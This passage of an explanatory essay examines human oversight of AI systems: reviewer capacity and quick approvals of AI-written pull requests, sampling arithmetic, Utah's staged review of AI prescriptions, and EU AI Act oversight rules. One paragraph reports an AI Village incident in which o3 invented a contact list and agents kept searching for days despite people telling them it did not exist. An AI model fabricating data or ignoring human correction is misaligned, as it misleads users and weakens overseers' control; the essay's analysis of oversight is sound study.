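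The number of pull requests that humans reviewed with comments grew from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that each person had limited capacity for detailed review, and that most of the extra load became quick approvals. Some approvals without comment may still have been careful, because a reviewer who reads a good change closely may have nothing to add, and an automated reviewer may already have raised the obvious points.

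He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures miss many defects and incidents, as well as code that becomes harder to maintain. The lost human review may therefore not have been catching much, or the effects of losing it may take longer to appear.

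There was also some evidence of real scrutiny. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. They were no less likely to receive a human review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source AI research code from 224 organisations, though it is harder to attribute to AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for those with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, so it seems to come from a few very active people. Among "fleet operators", a group with much stronger signs of automation, the review rate fell below 30%. But this group's rate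 was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written pull requests, so AI can't explain the whole difference.

When people can't review everything carefully, a builder has to choose between having them skim it all and having them read some of it properly. Suppose the shop's owner has time to read 130 of the 650 accepted fixes carefully, and would recognise 90% of the wrong ones she read. A random 130 would contain about 30 of the roughly 150 wrong fixes, and she would catch 27. Skimming all 650 is better only if she would catch more than 18% of the wrong ones that way. If she used a risk list or disagreements between reviewers to choose the 130, and this doubled the share of wrong fixes among them, she would catch 54, and skimming would have to catch more than 36% to do better.

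### Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions

One way to use limited human attention is to have a person approve every decision at first, then loosen that requirement as evidence builds up. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatment to adults. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. The system then produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's schedule.

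| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect | Not stated |

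To move to the next stage, the company must get written approval from the state and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. People approve every case at first, but by the end they review only a sample and the cases that set off risk triggers. Reviewing a case a week late is reasonable only if a mistake does little harm in that week, and the company chose acne partly because it considers the treatment low-risk.

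Meeting the targets would be weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. If none of the 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be almost 3%. More importantly, a dangerous prescription that the physicians stop in the first stage never reaches a patient, so an absence of harm at that stage shows only that the system is safe with two physicians checking it. The second stage is a better test of the system, but even if none of its 500 patients has a serious event, the true rate could still be 0.6%.

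Whether the AI meets an agreement target also depends on whose agreement counts. In the Doctronic pilot, the AI would have missed a 95% target if only the first physician's agreement counted (91%), but would have met it if approval by either physician was enough (97%). Physicians who see the AI's prescription before deciding may also approve treatments they would not have prescribed themselves.

By the third stage, the sample that physicians review will miss most errors. If the system writes 300 prescriptions in a month and 2% are wrong, a sample of 30 has a 45% chance of containing at least one of the wrong ones. Reviewing every side effect helps because side effects are evidence that doesn't depend on the system's assessment. A prescription that doesn't work may not trigger a review, though patients can message a physician at any time.

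The earlier renewal pilot has a longer review schedule, perhaps because it covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla relief from certain rules for 12 months. It states that this is not an endorsement, and Utah has not certified that the company's system is safe. Nolla has to follow the safety protocol in its proposal. Its terms of service cannot disclaim liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause, so loosening the review doesn't let the company pass that risk to its patients.

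### What official texts ask for

Reid and colleagues' report is non-binding guidance that the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. For agents that all belong to one organisation, Reid and colleagues treat human attention as a limited resource. They recommend that the organisation set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and track signs of strain, such as approvals per hour and how often reviewers overrule the agents. If the load goes over the limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. The company that He and colleagues studied instead routed more work around human review.

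The report also recommends slipping known errors into the approval queue and measuring how many of them reviewers catch. The organisation can also take real past cases, work out the right answers without time pressure, and compare them with what reviewers decide under their normal load. This measures $d$ directly. As when testing reviewer agents, the best cases would be real errors made by the organisation's own author agent.

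Reviewers also need the power to stop agents or undo what they have done. The report describes an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and another agent created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The search ended only when a person intervened to stop it. In a pipeline, a human objection sent as just another message may be no more effective than one from another agent.

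The European Union's AI Act legally requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. Awareness may not be enough, since a tired reviewer can know about the bias and still approve work too quickly. The article does not require providers to measure how many errors their overseers catch.

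The article requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and how people use it, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve every output. It is stricter about systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except where the law considers this disproportionate in areas such as policing and border control. These confirmations need to be separate for the same reason that agents' checks do.

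These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. According to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products such as toys and lifts. The online shop's code pipeline would probably not count as high-risk in either category.

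### A last sound check or a formality?

Physicians in Utah have made a strong case for keeping a person in every decision. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter objecting to the Doctronic pilot. They argued that each refill requires a clinical reassessment because the patient may have developed side effects or started another drug. Without one, they said, patients could stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the system automatically passes complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for one.

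The board's argument is convincing if the physician really reassesses the patient. Someone who examines a patient or asks a new question can learn something missing from the AI's records. The shop's owner also adds information when she remembers promising customers that they could order twice in an hour. But a physician who approves a long list of renewals from the AI's summaries has no more evidence than the AI had, and probably less time. The state's reply also has a weakness, because automatic escalation works only if the system recognises which cases are complex.

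Accountability is another reason to require human approval, separate from catching errors. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it answerable, so organisations need a person who is responsible for what it does. This justifies naming an owner for each pipeline, but it's a weak reason to have that owner sign every change, because being answerable for an error doesn't make anyone better at finding it.

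The results of He et al. suggest that human review becomes more of a formality as volume grows, even at a company whose reviewers kept writing as many comments as before. I expect the same in most pipelines that require a person to approve everything at the speed agents produce it.

A test with known errors could show whether a checkpoint has reached that point. If the shop's owner catches 30 of 40 bad fixes when she has an hour for each, but only 12 in an ordinary week, slowing the agents down or sending her fewer fixes would probably help more than adding a second signature.
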